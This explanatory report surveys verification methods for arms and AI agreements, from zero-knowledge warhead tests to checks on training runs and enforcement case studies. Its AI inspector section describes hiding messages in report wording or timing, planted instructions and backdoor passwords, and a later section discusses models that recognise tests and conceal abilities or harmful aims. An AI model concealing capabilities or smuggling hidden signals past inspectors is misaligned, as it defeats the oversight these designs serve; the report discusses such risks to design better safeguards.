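Treaties between the United States and Russia have mostly limited missiles, bombers and launchers, and have left large stocks of warheads in storage. To verify a treaty to dismantle those warheads, inspectors would need a way to tell real ones from dummies. They could make an image by passing neutrons through each item, but the image would reveal the warhead's design. Engineers have tried hiding the image inside a computer that shows only a green or red light, but the computer might leak the host country's secrets, or the host might have rigged it.

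In *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol* (2012), Glaser, Barak and Goldston proposed a test that never records the secret image. In their later version, *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014), the two sides first agree on the count each detector spot would show with nothing blocking the beam, say 1,000. A warhead blocks some neutrons, so the host secretly preloads each spot with the number a genuine warhead would block. If a spot would read 300 with a genuine warhead in place, the host preloads it with 700.

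| Spot | Genuine warhead adds | Preload | Total | Fake adds | Total with the fake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 700 | 1,000 | 300 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 550 | 450 | 1,000 | 700 | 1,150 |
| 3 | 800 | 200 | 1,000 | 800 | 1,000 |

With a genuine warhead, every spot shows about 1,000. The inspector could have predicted this result without a test, so they learn only that the item matches.

Real counts vary at random, typically by about the square root of the average. For an average of 1,000 that is about 32, so a total of 1,150 is very unlikely to be chance. The variation must not reveal anything either. If the preload were exactly 700 every time, only the other 300 would vary, typically by about 17, and an inspector who noticed this over many tests could work out the 300. Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016), in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*,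 avoid this problem by using neutrons for the preload as well, so that the preload also varies at random and the total varies by the same amount at every spot.

A host could try to cheat by preparing a preload that matches a fake. To prevent this, the test includes a reference warhead that the inspector already trusts, and the inspector decides at random which preloaded detector goes with which item. With one reference and one fake, the host has a 50% chance of a match. The chance of matching in all of five rounds with fresh preloads is about 3%.

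With more items, the host can present nine fakes alongside the reference warhead. All ten match their preloads only if the reference gets the one genuine preload, which has a 10% chance. If the detectors miss a mismatch 10% of the time, the host's chance of escaping detection is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 19%. Philippe and colleagues suggest that this may be low enough to deter cheating, and more rounds would reduce it further.

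Marleau and colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States found several weaknesses in the proposal. The test shows only that the items are the same, so without a trusted reference they could all be empty containers. Inspectors might get a reference by choosing a warhead at random from a deployed missile, but both sides would then have to guard it between inspections.

Mistakes can also reveal secrets. If the neutron source failed to switch on, the spot in the example would show its preload of 700, and the inspector could work out the missing 300. Slight misalignments could leak the design gradually over many tests. Marleau and colleagues suggest hiding the shape of the image by mixing the counts from different spots before the inspector sees them. But even the mixed counts may not be safe to show after a failed test.

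### What researchers have built and tested

Philippe and colleagues tried the method on a pattern of aluminium and steel cubes hidden under a cover, using seven detectors. The detectors recorded neutrons as visible bubbles, so they had no electronics to tamper with. When the hidden pattern matched the reference, the counts varied randomly around the expected total of 1,191. The test clearly exposed patterns with a steel cube added or removed, or with left and right swapped. Replacing one steel cube with aluminium was harder to detect. A genuine item would deviate as much as this altered pattern did about 1.3% of the time, so inspectors would probably want to repeat the test before accusing anyone.

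This method is also not fully sensitive to changes in isotopes (variants of the same element). A host might keep its weapons-grade plutonium and present a core of the same shape made from lower-grade plutonium. *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances* (Engel and Danagoulian, 2019) addressed this with slower neutrons, which different isotopes absorb at different energies. The host puts a filter of secret composition in the beam to disguise the reading, and the inspector compares the reference and the test item through the same filter.

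They used molybdenum and tungsten to stand in for two isotopes of plutonium. A test of about five minutes per object easily distinguished a 90:10 mixture from a 50:50 one. A box designed to imitate a cylinder passed when the beam hit it head on, but failed when they turned it. The main drawback is that the explosive around a warhead's core blocks most slow neutrons, so the host would have to take the warhead apart first. Kowitt, Moore and colleagues have since built a simple circuit that counts neutrons only at selected energies and so records less about the warhead (*Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier*, 2026).

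The Sandia researchers developed a different design that contains no secrets for the host to protect, so inspectors can examine the whole machine before and after the test. A detector sits between two items, inside a rotating mask. Wherever one side of the mask blocks radiation, the opposite side lets it through. A steady count as the mask turns means that the items match. Suppose each item contributes 600 counts when the mask is open towards it and 100 when the mask is closed. The total is then 700 whichever way the mask faces. If one item were weaker and gave 500 and 80, the total would alternate between 680 and 600.

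The final report on this project, called COGNIZANT, describes tests on plutonium oxide and, in August 2025, on two assemblies at the Pantex nuclear weapons plant in Texas (Marleau, 2025). The assemblies resembled warheads without their explosives. The team reported that its machines could confirm a match and detect a difference using both neutrons and gamma rays. If no matching pair was available, the plan allowed the team to measure one object twice, which would be an easier test than comparing two separately built warheads.

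The gamma-ray version had to complete a useful comparison within an hour. *Demonstration and Concept of Operations for a Zero-Knowledge Protocol Passive Imaging Measurement* (Sweany, Marleau and colleagues, 2025) reports twenty laboratory trials in which mismatched items raised alarms about as often as the team's model predicted. But saved data from many repeated tests could reveal some of the design, because the count fluctuates slightly as the edges of the mask pass each item.

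### An AI inspector that can be wiped

Zero-knowledge proofs suit precise questions, such as whether a total is below a limit. Many agreements involve vaguer questions, such as whether a laboratory is really studying vaccines. A human inspector could find out by reading the laboratory's emails and notebooks, but would remember any secrets they contained.

An AI inspector might be able to check a laboratory's compliance without revealing its secrets. The two sides would first agree on a model, a list of questions and the form of the answers. The laboratory would then load its records onto a sealed computer, where the AI would read them and ask for anything that seemed to be missing. Both sides would receive the same report, including how complete the records appeared and whether there were signs of tampering. Finally, they would wipe the computer.

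The laboratory has to be confident that nothing else leaves the machine. Wiping it does not help if the AI has already sent the records elsewhere, and the report itself could contain a hidden message. Ten yes-or-no answers can encode at most one of 1,024 messages, but a written report that offers a choice between two synonyms in 128 places could encode an entire modern encryption key. Even the time of delivery could be a signal. It is therefore safer to fix the form of the answers and release them at a set time. Because a bare "no" is a poor basis for an accusation, the two sides also need to agree on what further evidence would be disclosed after a bad result.

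The other side has to be confident that the agreed AI is the one running, which trusted hardware could certify, and that it will judge the records honestly. The laboratory controls everything the AI reads and could hide instructions in a document, or include a secret password if someone had trained the model to change its behaviour on seeing one. Both sides would therefore want to examine the model beforehand and test it on mock archives in which they had planted violations.

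An AI inspector would also have to be very accurate. Suppose 2% of the laboratories it inspects are breaking the rules, and it catches 90% of violators but wrongly accuses 5% of the others. In 1,000 inspections it would make 18 correct accusations and 49 false ones. A wrongly accused laboratory might be able to clear its name only by opening the records it wanted to protect. This makes treaties a poor first use for AI inspectors. A company could first use one to show an investor that its finances are sound, or to show a customer that its goods come from ethical sources without naming its suppliers.

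### False records and compromised chips

None of these tools can verify that the original information is true. A zero-knowledge proof would have confirmed that countries' reports of CFC-11 production added up to zero, even while factories in eastern China were making it. Air measurements exposed the violation. Signed meter readings are harder to fake than a company's own accounts, but a meter at a declared factory can't measure what a secret one makes. A proof about declared sites is therefore of little use unless inspectors have an independent way to find undeclared ones.

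Chips are another weak point, and researchers have extracted secret keys from commercial ones more than once. Using two chips from rival manufacturers makes a false answer less likely to pass but a leak more likely. Suppose each chip has a 5% chance of being compromised, independently of the other. If both run the same calculation and the parties compare the results, a false answer can pass only if both chips are compromised, which has a 0.25% chance. But both chips now hold the secrets, so the chance that at least one can leak them rises to almost 10%. If the data were split into shares, as in the table of chemical companies, a thief would have to compromise both chips to read anything.

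### When the mathematics weakens

The mathematics behind the tools can fail too. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased AI models. The flaws are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. The companies said the flaws posed no immediate threat to the public and withheld the details. They recommended moving to the newer "post-quantum" standards, which the weaknesses do not affect, and plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that the US National Security Agency had called for a faster move three days before the announcement.

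Because the statement doesn't name any algorithms, outsiders can't tell which verification systems it affects. Newer mathematics isn't automatically safe either. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described an AI-assisted attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist attacks by quantum computers. A treaty that may last decades should therefore let members replace an algorithm without renegotiating its other terms.

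Replacing an encryption algorithm protects only future records, because a rival may already have copied the old ones and can read them once it breaks the old encryption. No commitment can rule out both exposure and substitution of a record, though designers can choose which to risk. One design keeps the record hidden even if someone breaks the mathematics, but that person could then substitute a different record. The other makes substitution impossible but may eventually expose the record. Permanent hiding will often be the better choice for a treaty, because military secrets can matter for decades, while a proof has to convince inspectors only when they check it.

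The neutron tests don't have this weakness, because they hide a warhead's design physically, not behind a hard mathematical problem. Splitting figures into random shares doesn't depend on such a problem either, although the companies still need a secure way to send each other the shares.

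## Checking compliance with limits on AI development

Suppose the United States and China agreed not to release large new AI models without declaring them and testing them for dangerous abilities. Holding back makes sense for one side only if it is confident that the other has to hold back too, as Wagman (2026) argues in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*. But neither would hand over its best models as evidence of compliance, because a rival could copy them.

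Training is the easiest stage of AI development to monitor. During training, a developer sets a model's internal numbers, called weights, by running huge amounts of data through thousands of specialised chips.

### What outsiders can see

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) focuses on projects that use thousands of AI chips for several months. Such projects are hard to hide completely. Few companies can make the chips, so inspectors could trace them from the factory. If each chip draws about a kilowatt, 10,000 of them need about 10 megawatts, not counting the power for cooling, and the heat may show up in infrared satellite images. Many people also know about the work. The papers on the models GPT-4, Llama 3 and Gemini list 287, 529 and 1,254 contributors, respectively.

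From outside, a data centre looks much the same whether it is training a model, answering customers' questions or simulating the weather. Data centres can also be hard to find, because ordinary factories use a lot of electricity too, and a state could build a data centre underground or under water. The data passing between chips would reveal far more about what they are doing, but inspectors need access to the building to record it. Testing a company's public products doesn't help if the company keeps its most dangerous model to itself.

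Inspectors therefore have to establish four things:

1. The declared training runs happened as the developer described them.
2. The resulting models, and the data and code behind them, meet the agreed rules.
3. The declared data centres did no other large jobs.
4. There are no large undeclared collections of chips.

A cheat has to get past only one of these checks. If inspectors have a 90% chance of catching a violation with each of the first three checks, but only a 30% chance of finding a secret data centre, a careful cheat will build a secret data centre.

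### Six layers of verification

Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification. Each is a set of methods that could cover all four checks if fully developed.

A feature called secure boot lets an AI chip start only with approved software. That software could log every job and sign a certificate stating, for example, which code and data produced a model. This would expose false declarations and undeclared jobs. Chips could also refuse to run forbidden jobs, which would make a secret data centre useless. But if a chip needs an inspector's permission to run, the inspector can switch it off, so Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any such action.

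Some of this layer's features already exist, and the UK AI Security Institute has used them in a pilot of confidential safety tests with Anthropic. However, a state could evade the layer by tampering with its chips or exploiting flaws in their design. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module that had a high security certification. Baker and colleagues doubt that current or next-generation chips could withstand a determined government. Replacing four million insecure chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

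Network taps record a sample of the data that chips or servers exchange, so that inspectors can compare it with the declared job. A cheat could encrypt the data or send it by another route. Taps between servers are more practical than taps on individual chips, which would capture more but require manufacturers to redesign some of their most advanced hardware. Even between servers, recording everything on a connection that carries 100 gigabytes a second would fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds. Nobody has yet worked out how to prove from such recordings that a data centre ran only the declared code.

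Analog sensors could measure each chip's power use, temperature or electromagnetic signals and show whether a data centre did more computing than its owner declared. Inspectors would also repeat parts of the declared work to check that it was genuine. An owner could cheat by hiding a small job within the margin of error, or by padding the declared job with calculations it never ran. Power meters are common, but it is hard to convert their readings into an amount of computing because a chip may do anywhere from under 1% to about 90% of the useful work it is capable of.

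**Whistleblower programmes** let employees report secret projects, false declarations and tampering with the other layers. A government might watch its staff closely, so Baker and colleagues propose that employees regularly visit a nearby building that the inspectors control. If every visit lasts the same amount of time, nobody watching can tell who reported something. Rewards or offers of asylum could encourage people to come forward. The main way to evade this layer is to use a small, loyal team and tell everyone else as little as possible.

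**Interviews.** Inspectors could ask employees a narrow set of agreed questions and look for inconsistencies, but employees who are hiding something can rehearse their answers. More reliable lie detectors would help, but Baker and colleagues do not recommend developing them because governments could abuse them.

National intelligence services can use spies, intercepted messages and hacking to uncover any kind of violation without the other side's cooperation. Good counterintelligence can defeat these methods, and a country with weak intelligence services has to rely on what countries with stronger ones choose to share.

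The last three layers could start soon, since governments already use all three elsewhere. These layers will weaken if AI takes over more of the research, because fewer people will know what a project is doing. The technical layers need much more development. Baker and colleagues found that, in early 2025, the specific problems they list were receiving little or no work. One related line of research received $4.1 million in grants in 2024.

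Using several layers helps most when they fail for different reasons. If each of the six layers has a 30% chance of catching a violation, independently of the others, at least one will catch it 88% of the time. But a small, loyal team might defeat whistleblowing, interviews and spying at once. If those three always succeed or fail together, the chance falls to 76%.

### Using inspectors instead of new technology

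Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, also conclude that most of the technical methods need years of research. They are still hopeful because physical access can often replace the missing technology. For example, a future chip might prove its location by how quickly it answers signals from servers around the world. Until such chips exist, inspectors can visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none are removed.

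Scher and Thiergart recommend keeping track of chips instead of searching for secret data centres, which may be hard to find. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* goes further and proposes that inspectors work alongside a laboratory's staff. It compares hiding a large training run from them to taking off from a runway without air-traffic control noticing.

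Placing inspectors beside AI researchers involves a trade-off between transparency and security, because the inspectors could learn a great deal. Scher and Thiergart assume that governments have the political will to accept this. New technology is therefore most useful for making the same checks acceptable to governments that would refuse this access.

One proposal is to place a secure processor beside each AI chip, in an enclosure that destroys the chip if someone tampers with it. The processor could check the chip's memory against the declared job. Scher and Thiergart estimated that engineers could design and test one version in under two years and then fit it to existing chips. Money may not be the main obstacle. In an interview that Rodriguez and Cox (2026) published, Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who forecasts AI progress, estimated that the first verification hardware would cost less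 than $10 billion, or between 0.1% and 1% of the cost of each new data centre.

In November 2026, Chinese and Western researchers set out three complementary approaches, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026, in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*). The methods above fit these categories fairly well, since inspections and interviews are oversight, repeating a calculation gives a kind of proof, and secure chips and network taps are infrastructure. Shih and colleagues present the approaches as material for dialogue, and say that finding arrangements the US and China can both accept will take more research and testing.

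### Checking one training run

Suppose a treaty requires safety tests for any model whose training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, which we can call one unit. A company with 10,000 chips declares a training run of 7.2 units over 100 days. It says that the chips spent the rest of their time serving customers. Inspectors could check this in four steps:

1. They count the chips, match their serial numbers to the manufacturer's records and check the cameras. Over 100 days, 10,000 chips provide 24 million chip-hours.
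2. They collect the logs. The company saved the model's weights every 2.4 hours, which divides the run into 1,000 segments. It gave the inspectors a cryptographic fingerprint of each saved copy at the time, so it can't rewrite the record now.
3. They compare the declared work with the time available. At full speed, a million chip-hours would provide 0.9 units, but chips spend much of their time waiting for data. At 40% efficiency, the training run needed 20 million chip-hours, and serving customers accounts for the other 4 million.
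4. They pick 50 segments at random and repeat them on computers that both sides trust. If each result closely matches the next saved copy, the records are probably genuine. This takes a million chip-hours, or about three weeks on 2,000 chips.

If the company faked 10% of the segments, the spot check would almost certainly include at least one of them. If it faked 1%, the chance would be about 40%. The company could better avoid detection by joining the records of two runs so that only one segment is wrong. The spot check would find that segment 5% of the time. Inspectors can counter this with quick tests on every segment, such as checking that the weights never change abruptly.

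The company could also fake a training run by choosing data that produces the results it wants. Inspectors can make this harder by requiring the company to train on the data in a random order. They can also check that each saved copy of the model shows the effects of the data it was supposedly just trained on. Baker and colleagues point out that these defences have had only limited testing and that someone may invent new attacks. Even an honest run may not repeat exactly, because the chips' calculations vary slightly, so inspectors have to allow for small differences.

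A more promising place to hide is in the efficiency figure. Suppose the company's engineers secretly did better than 40%.

| True efficiency | Chip-hours for the declared run | Chip-hours left over | Largest secret run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 20 million | 0 | 0 |
| 45% | 17.8 million | 2.2 million | 0.9 units |
| 50% | 16 million | 4 million | 1.8 units |

At 50% efficiency, the company could train a second model well above the treaty's threshold without using any undeclared chips. If inspectors assumed 50% to be safe, an honest company that reached only 40% couldn't account for 4 million chip-hours. Baker and colleagues suggest helping companies reach the assumed efficiency. Inspectors could also compare the chips' power use over time with the pattern they expect from the declared job.

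### Hidden chips, scattered sites and better algorithms

All of these checks could succeed while a secret data centre runs elsewhere. Kokotajlo estimates that about 99% of the computing power relevant to AI is in large data centres that countries could declare, and argues that a secret project using smuggled chips could not keep up with the open ones. The argument is plausible as long as the open projects keep advancing. If all the declared chips could complete a training run in 100 days, the remaining 1% would need about 27 years to complete the same run.

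A long pause in AI development would make a secret project more dangerous. If better algorithms halved the computing needed each year, a training run that would take a secret set of chips about 27 years at the start of the pause could take the same chips about ten months five years later. Baker and colleagues accept that a treaty probably can't keep a given ability out of reach forever, and see verification as a way to gain time to prepare defences. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) have drafted an agreement that would also restrict dangerous research. But research on algorithms is harder to monitor than a large training run because it can involve far fewer people and chips.

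Kokotajlo's *AI 2040: Plan A* would make AI companies publish nearly everything about how they train their models. This would ease the conflict between inspections and secrecy, because the companies would have fewer secrets to protect. However, it would also give any secret project the latest algorithms.

A cheat could also spread a training run over many small sites, so a rule that exempts data centres with fewer than 5,000 chips might leave a large gap. Scher and Thiergart favour limiting how fast data can leave each group of, say, 128 chips. Chips training a model together have to exchange huge updates, while chips serving customers mostly send out text. If the limit were one megabyte a second, a group generating 10,000 words a second would need less than a tenth of it, but sending one full update for a model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, would take 23 days.

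If engineers learned to compress the updates a hundredfold, each would take less than six hours, so the limit might have to become stricter over time. The limit would also do little to stop methods that improve a model by having it write many answers and learn from the best ones. Most of that work is writing the answers, and many separate groups of chips could do this before sending the results to a smaller training site.

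### Models that hide their abilities

Even if inspectors know exactly which model they are testing, the test may not reveal what the model can do. The model may contain a backdoor that the test doesn't trigger, or it might recognise the test and hide its abilities or aims, even if nobody intended it to. Kokotajlo thinks it quite plausible that a very capable model with harmful aims would conceal them until it no longer needed to.

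A limit on the size of training runs avoids this problem, because inspectors can measure how much computing a run used without relying on the model's behaviour. But size is only a rough guide to danger, and it becomes a worse one as algorithms improve. Inspectors could also check the training data for signs that the developer taught the model to deceive them. This might expose deliberate cheating, but it is less likely to reveal a tendency to deceive that training produced by accident.

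### Why a leader might refuse to sign

A country that leads in AI may prefer to keep its lead. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) notes that a lead of even a few months could be an important advantage if AI progress speeds up. Scher and Thiergart acknowledge that the United States might not need an agreement, at least for a while, if strict export controls and very strong security preserved its lead.

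Under Coe and Vaynman's condition, a decisive lead could make a deal impossible. In the earlier example, the weapon was worth 6 to the country that might cheat, and a 16% chance of detection in each period was enough to deter cheating. If the weapon were worth more than about 21, even certain detection would not deter cheating, because it might succeed before the other side could respond. Faster detection would help, as it does in Fearon's model.

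The best reply is that racing is also dangerous for the country in the lead. According to an essay in Lawfare, the winner might gain unassailable military dominance, but the loser could face annihilation. No country can be sure it will win. Kokotajlo adds that AI threatens its owner in ways that nuclear weapons do not. He thinks that under current conditions AI systems are more likely than not to turn on the people who built them, and that a leader could use superhuman AI to seize power at home.

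Suppose the leading country thinks it has a 70% chance of winning the AI race. Winning is worth 100 to it, losing is worth −100, and a deal is worth 30. Racing is then worth 40 on average, so the country races. If there is also a 20% chance that the winner loses control of its AI, which would be as bad as losing, racing is worth only 12, and the country signs the deal. With these numbers, the country prefers the deal once the chance of losing control exceeds about 7%. Two governments with the same intelligence about each other could therefore disagree about a treaty if they disagree about how hard AI is to control.

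The country that is behind also has to gain something from a deal. Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and that the United States should be ready to threaten trade restrictions to encourage a mutual deal. Kokotajlo would instead let other countries catch up, which gives them a better reason to sign but makes the deal less attractive to the leading country.

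Either side may also worry about what happens if the deal collapses. By then the world might have ten or a hundred times as much computing power, so the race would resume much faster. Kokotajlo suggests destroying any data centres built after the agreement if it breaks down. Governments would have to promise this credibly, even though each would have a strong reason to keep its new data centres. He thinks something like his plan has a 5–20% chance of happening, and that even then the chance of catastrophe would be roughly 15%.

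### Where policy stands

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed the letter *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI research. Verification between states would be an obvious part of that effort, but the letter does not propose a treaty or a particular method of checking.

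Most proposals since then involve checks on companies. In September, New York legislators called on AI laboratories to negotiate a framework for pacing their work that third parties could verify (New York State Assembly, 2026). *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026) reports that in the same month Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to slow down. Companies that coordinate this way may face legal trouble, and chatbot subscribers have already brought an antitrust suit over the industry's support for a slowdown.

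In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei proposed legislation requiring risk assessments and outside testing. It would also put evaluators inside companies, let the government block risky training, and perhaps make a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. These measures would let a government check its own companies, but would not let China and the United States check each other.

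The same is true of the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September 2026. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are not due until a month later.

Domestic checks could still make an international agreement easier. Scher and Thiergart note that many of the same methods work for both, so domestic auditors could learn which logs are useful and which are easy to fake. But China would have little reason to trust an auditor that an American company had chosen and paid. It would need its own access, or equipment that its engineers had helped design and test.

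Talks on AI between the United States and China are at an early stage. China announced a dialogue on AI as a formal result of the May 2026 summit in Beijing, but Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* reported that the United States had issued no matching statement. The two countries could start by testing equipment together, which would not commit either to a limit. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) cites the joint American and Soviet measurements of nuclear tests in 1988 as a precedent.

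## Detecting violations and acting on them

Getting from a suspicion to a consequence usually takes five steps:

1. Detection: a sensor, a comparison of records or a tip suggests that something is wrong.
2. Selection: officials choose which cases to investigate, because they can't look into all of them.
3. Proof: they establish what happened and who was responsible.
4. Penalty: they impose a fine or some other consequence.
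5. Appeal: the accused can challenge the decision before someone independent.

Cheap sensors and AI have mostly improved detection and selection, while proof, penalties and appeals still depend on officials, laws and courts. Treaties often give nobody the power to carry out these later steps, so the best evidence on how all the steps work together comes from enforcement within countries.

### Choosing whom to inspect

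Suppose an agency oversees 10,000 factories, and 2% of them are illegally dumping waste. Its software flags 90% of the violators and wrongly flags 5% of the other factories, the same rates as the AI inspector in the earlier laboratory example.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking the rules | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Complying | 490 | 9,310 | 9,800 |
| Total | 670 | 9,330 | 10,000 |

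Inspectors will find violations at about 27% of the flagged factories, compared with 2% if they chose factories at random, so the software is a good way to decide where to inspect. But nearly three quarters of the flags are false, so a flag alone is very poor grounds for a fine.

Now suppose the agency can carry out 300 inspections a year, and an inspection always uncovers any violation. If inspectors choose factories at random, a violator has a 3% chance of getting caught. If they choose only from the flagged factories, the chance is about 40%. To deter cheating, the fine times the chance of detection has to match the gain from cheating, so the fine needed falls from about 33 times the gain to about 2.5 times. Honest factories are also better off on average, because their chance of an unnecessary inspection falls from 3% to 2.2%. However, the same honest factories may get flagged every year,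 perhaps because their old equipment makes them look suspicious.

The software will become less useful if violators learn what triggers a flag. Suppose it then flags only half of them. The agency could discover this by inspecting some unflagged factories at random, but this would be slow. The share of unflagged factories that break the rules would have risen from about one in 467 to one in 94, so 30 random inspections would probably find no violations in either case. Tips from employees and neighbours may reveal what the software is missing sooner.

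### Satellite alerts in the Amazon

By 2004, people had cleared nearly 15% of Brazil's original Amazon forest, mostly illegally. Ibama, the federal environmental police, relied on its own intelligence and a telephone hotline to find new clearings, and its officers often arrived too late to do much. That year Brazil introduced DETER, a system that compares satellite images of the same place on different dates and sends Ibama the location of any recent forest loss.

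Ibama's officers nearly always issue a fine when they find illegal clearing, but few offenders pay. The officers can also seize or destroy tractors and other machinery, which is an immediate and expensive loss for the owners. To do this, they usually have to arrive before the clearing is finished, because owners seldom leave their machinery behind afterward.

Measuring how well this works is difficult because officers go where deforestation is worst. A simple comparison of places with more and less enforcement finds no effect. *DETER-ing Deforestation in the Amazon* (Assunção, Gandour and Rocha, 2023) solves this problem by using cloud cover. DETER can't see through clouds, so Ibama is less likely to send officers to a cloudy area even if people are clearing forest there. This gives something close to a natural experiment, as long as clouds don't affect deforestation in some other way. The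 paper therefore adjusts for rainfall, temperature, crop prices and lasting differences between places.

A study of 521 municipalities from 2006 to 2016 used the number of deforestation fines to measure the presence of Ibama, Brazil's environmental enforcement agency. Municipalities received fewer fines in cloudier years, and weaker enforcement led to more deforestation the next year. On average, increasing enforcement by half reduced deforestation by about 25%. The estimate is imprecise, since its standard error implies a 95% range of roughly 2% to 48%.

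Assunção and colleagues also simulated what would have happened without DETER. People cleared 69,500 square kilometres of forest from 2007 to 2016. In the simulations, they would have cleared 279,000 if enforcement had kept its earlier level and pattern, and 338,000 if there had been no enforcement. The combined budgets of Ibama and the space agency that runs DETER, which also covered other work, were $6.85 billion, or about $250 per hectare of forest saved. But the simulations assume much larger changes in enforcement than clouds ever caused, and they use a version of the estimate that is barely statistically significant. The amount of forest saved is therefore less certain than the finding that enforcement worked.

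The study doesn't show whether people stopped clearing forest because they feared getting caught or because they had lost their machinery. If fear was the main reason, a government copying the system could get similar results with other heavy penalties, but if it was the loss of machinery, the government would need officers who can reach remote places within days or weeks. Either way, the alerts were useful because they went to an agency with the power to act on them.

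### Payment cards in Andhra Pradesh

Some technologies reduce the need to detect and punish violations by making them harder to commit. India's rural employment programme guarantees every rural household 100 days of paid work a year. Local officials record who worked, and the state then releases the wages. A corrupt official could report that a real person had worked when they had not, and keep the wages without that person knowing.

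The state of Andhra Pradesh introduced biometric smartcards to check people's identities before paying them wages or pensions. For *Building State Capacity*, Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar (2016) worked with the state to randomise the order in which 157 subdistricts, home to 19 million people, received the system. Differences between early and late subdistricts should therefore reflect the system rather than, say, better local government.

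After two years, only about half of payments in the early subdistricts used the cards. The results below compare all recipients in those subdistricts with recipients in subdistricts still waiting for the system, so they measure the effect of an incomplete rollout.

| Employment programme | Effect of the new system |
|---|---|
| Share of wages lost to corruption | Down 12.7 percentage points, from about 31% |
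| Household earnings from the programme | Up 24%, with no change in government spending |
| Share of households that got work | Up 7.1 percentage points, from 42% |
| Delay between work and payment | Down 5.8 to 10 days |
| Time spent collecting each payment | Down 22 minutes |

The share of households with work rose, even though stricter identity checks might have been expected to exclude people. Muralidharan and colleagues attribute the rise to a fall in fictitious work. Once officials could no longer easily collect wages in someone else's name, they had reason to provide more real work for the wages they claimed. Losses in the pension programme, which were smaller to begin with, fell by 2.8 percentage points, or nearly half.

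Besides adding biometric checks, the new system gave banks responsibility for the payments and moved the place of payment closer to people's homes. Payments became faster throughout the villages that switched, including for people without a card, but corruption fell only among people who had received cards. This suggests that the change in how payments were delivered made them faster and the biometric checks reduced fraud. This part of the evidence is weaker, however, because the state did not randomise the delivery changes and the biometric checks separately.

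The cards cost the employment programme about $4 million and reduced its losses to corruption by an estimated $38.5 million a year. Most of that reduction is a transfer from corrupt officials to workers, not new wealth, but the workers' time savings alone were worth about $4.5 million.

A failed fingerprint check can leave someone without money for food, so average gains could hide serious harm. The researchers found that subdistricts with the new system did at least as well as the others across the whole range of outcomes, from the worst-off households to the best-off. This is reassuring, but it doesn't prove that nobody lost out, because the households at the bottom may not be the same ones as before. At least 90% of the people who had used the cards preferred them to the old system.

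Other governments may not get the same results. VoxDev's *Smartcards for smarter payments* points out that Andhra Pradesh had more administrative capacity than many Indian states and put a lot of political effort into the project. Muralidharan and colleagues mention an earlier scheme to monitor nurses' attendance. After the government took it over from a charity, people with an interest in its failure undermined it. Monitoring technology can therefore fail when it depends on the people whose income or convenience it threatens.

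### Methane alerts that go unanswered

Detection has advanced much further than enforcement for methane, a greenhouse gas about 80 times as powerful as carbon dioxide over 20 years. The UN Environment Programme's Methane Alert and Response System (MARS) uses satellites to find large leaks, mainly from oil and gas facilities, and alerts governments and companies free of charge. According to UNRIC's *AI helping UN detect methane emissions* (2026), a UN press release, MARS has analysed over 1.3 million satellite observations since 2023. AI lets its analysts process 12 to 15 times as much data, and an analyst checks every leak the AI finds before MARS sends an alert.

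Bloomberg Government's *Polluters Are Starting to Heed to UN Methane Warnings* (2025) reported a sharp rise in the share of methane alerts that receive any answer, but Global Issues' *Satellites can now spot methane leaks in real time* (2026) shows that the share has barely risen since.

| Reported | Share of alerts answered |
|---|---|
| A year before October 2025 | 1% |
| October 2025 | 12% |
| July 2026 | 13% |

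MARS has sent more than 5,000 alerts to 33 countries, according to Bloomberg Philanthropies, which is funding an effort to get more of them answered. The UN wants countries to respond to 80% of alerts, and only ten do.

An answer doesn't necessarily mean that anyone has fixed the leak. Sustainability Online's *Action to address methane emissions continues to accelerate* (2026) reports that by November 2026, MARS had confirmed action on 46 major sources in 13 countries. This is less than one source for every hundred alerts, but the share of sources fixed must be higher because a single source can trigger many alerts. The five most recent fixes dealt with sources of 125,000 tonnes of methane, with a climate effect similar to the annual emissions of nearly 2.5 million cars. But in October 2025, atmospheric measurements showed that efforts to stop leaks had so far had little effect on global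 emissions.

MARS has no power to punish anyone, so its alerts should work best when an operator didn't know about a leak and can make money by selling the gas instead of losing it. An operator has much less reason to act on an alert when the repair costs more than the gas is worth.

Lack of interest is not the only reason for silence. The UN Environment Programme says that low response rates in some countries reflect technical barriers, as New Energy World reports. A ministry may not know which company owns a well, or have anyone who can interpret a satellite image. The IEA's *Responding to Satellite Notifications from the Methane Alert and Response System*, guidance from the International Energy Agency, therefore sets out a procedure for governments:

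1. An official receives the alert and decides how urgent it is, depending on the size of the leak and whether it has happened before.
2. The official notifies the likely operator.
3. The operator finds the source, fixes it or plans a repair, and reports back.
4. The official checks the operator's response.
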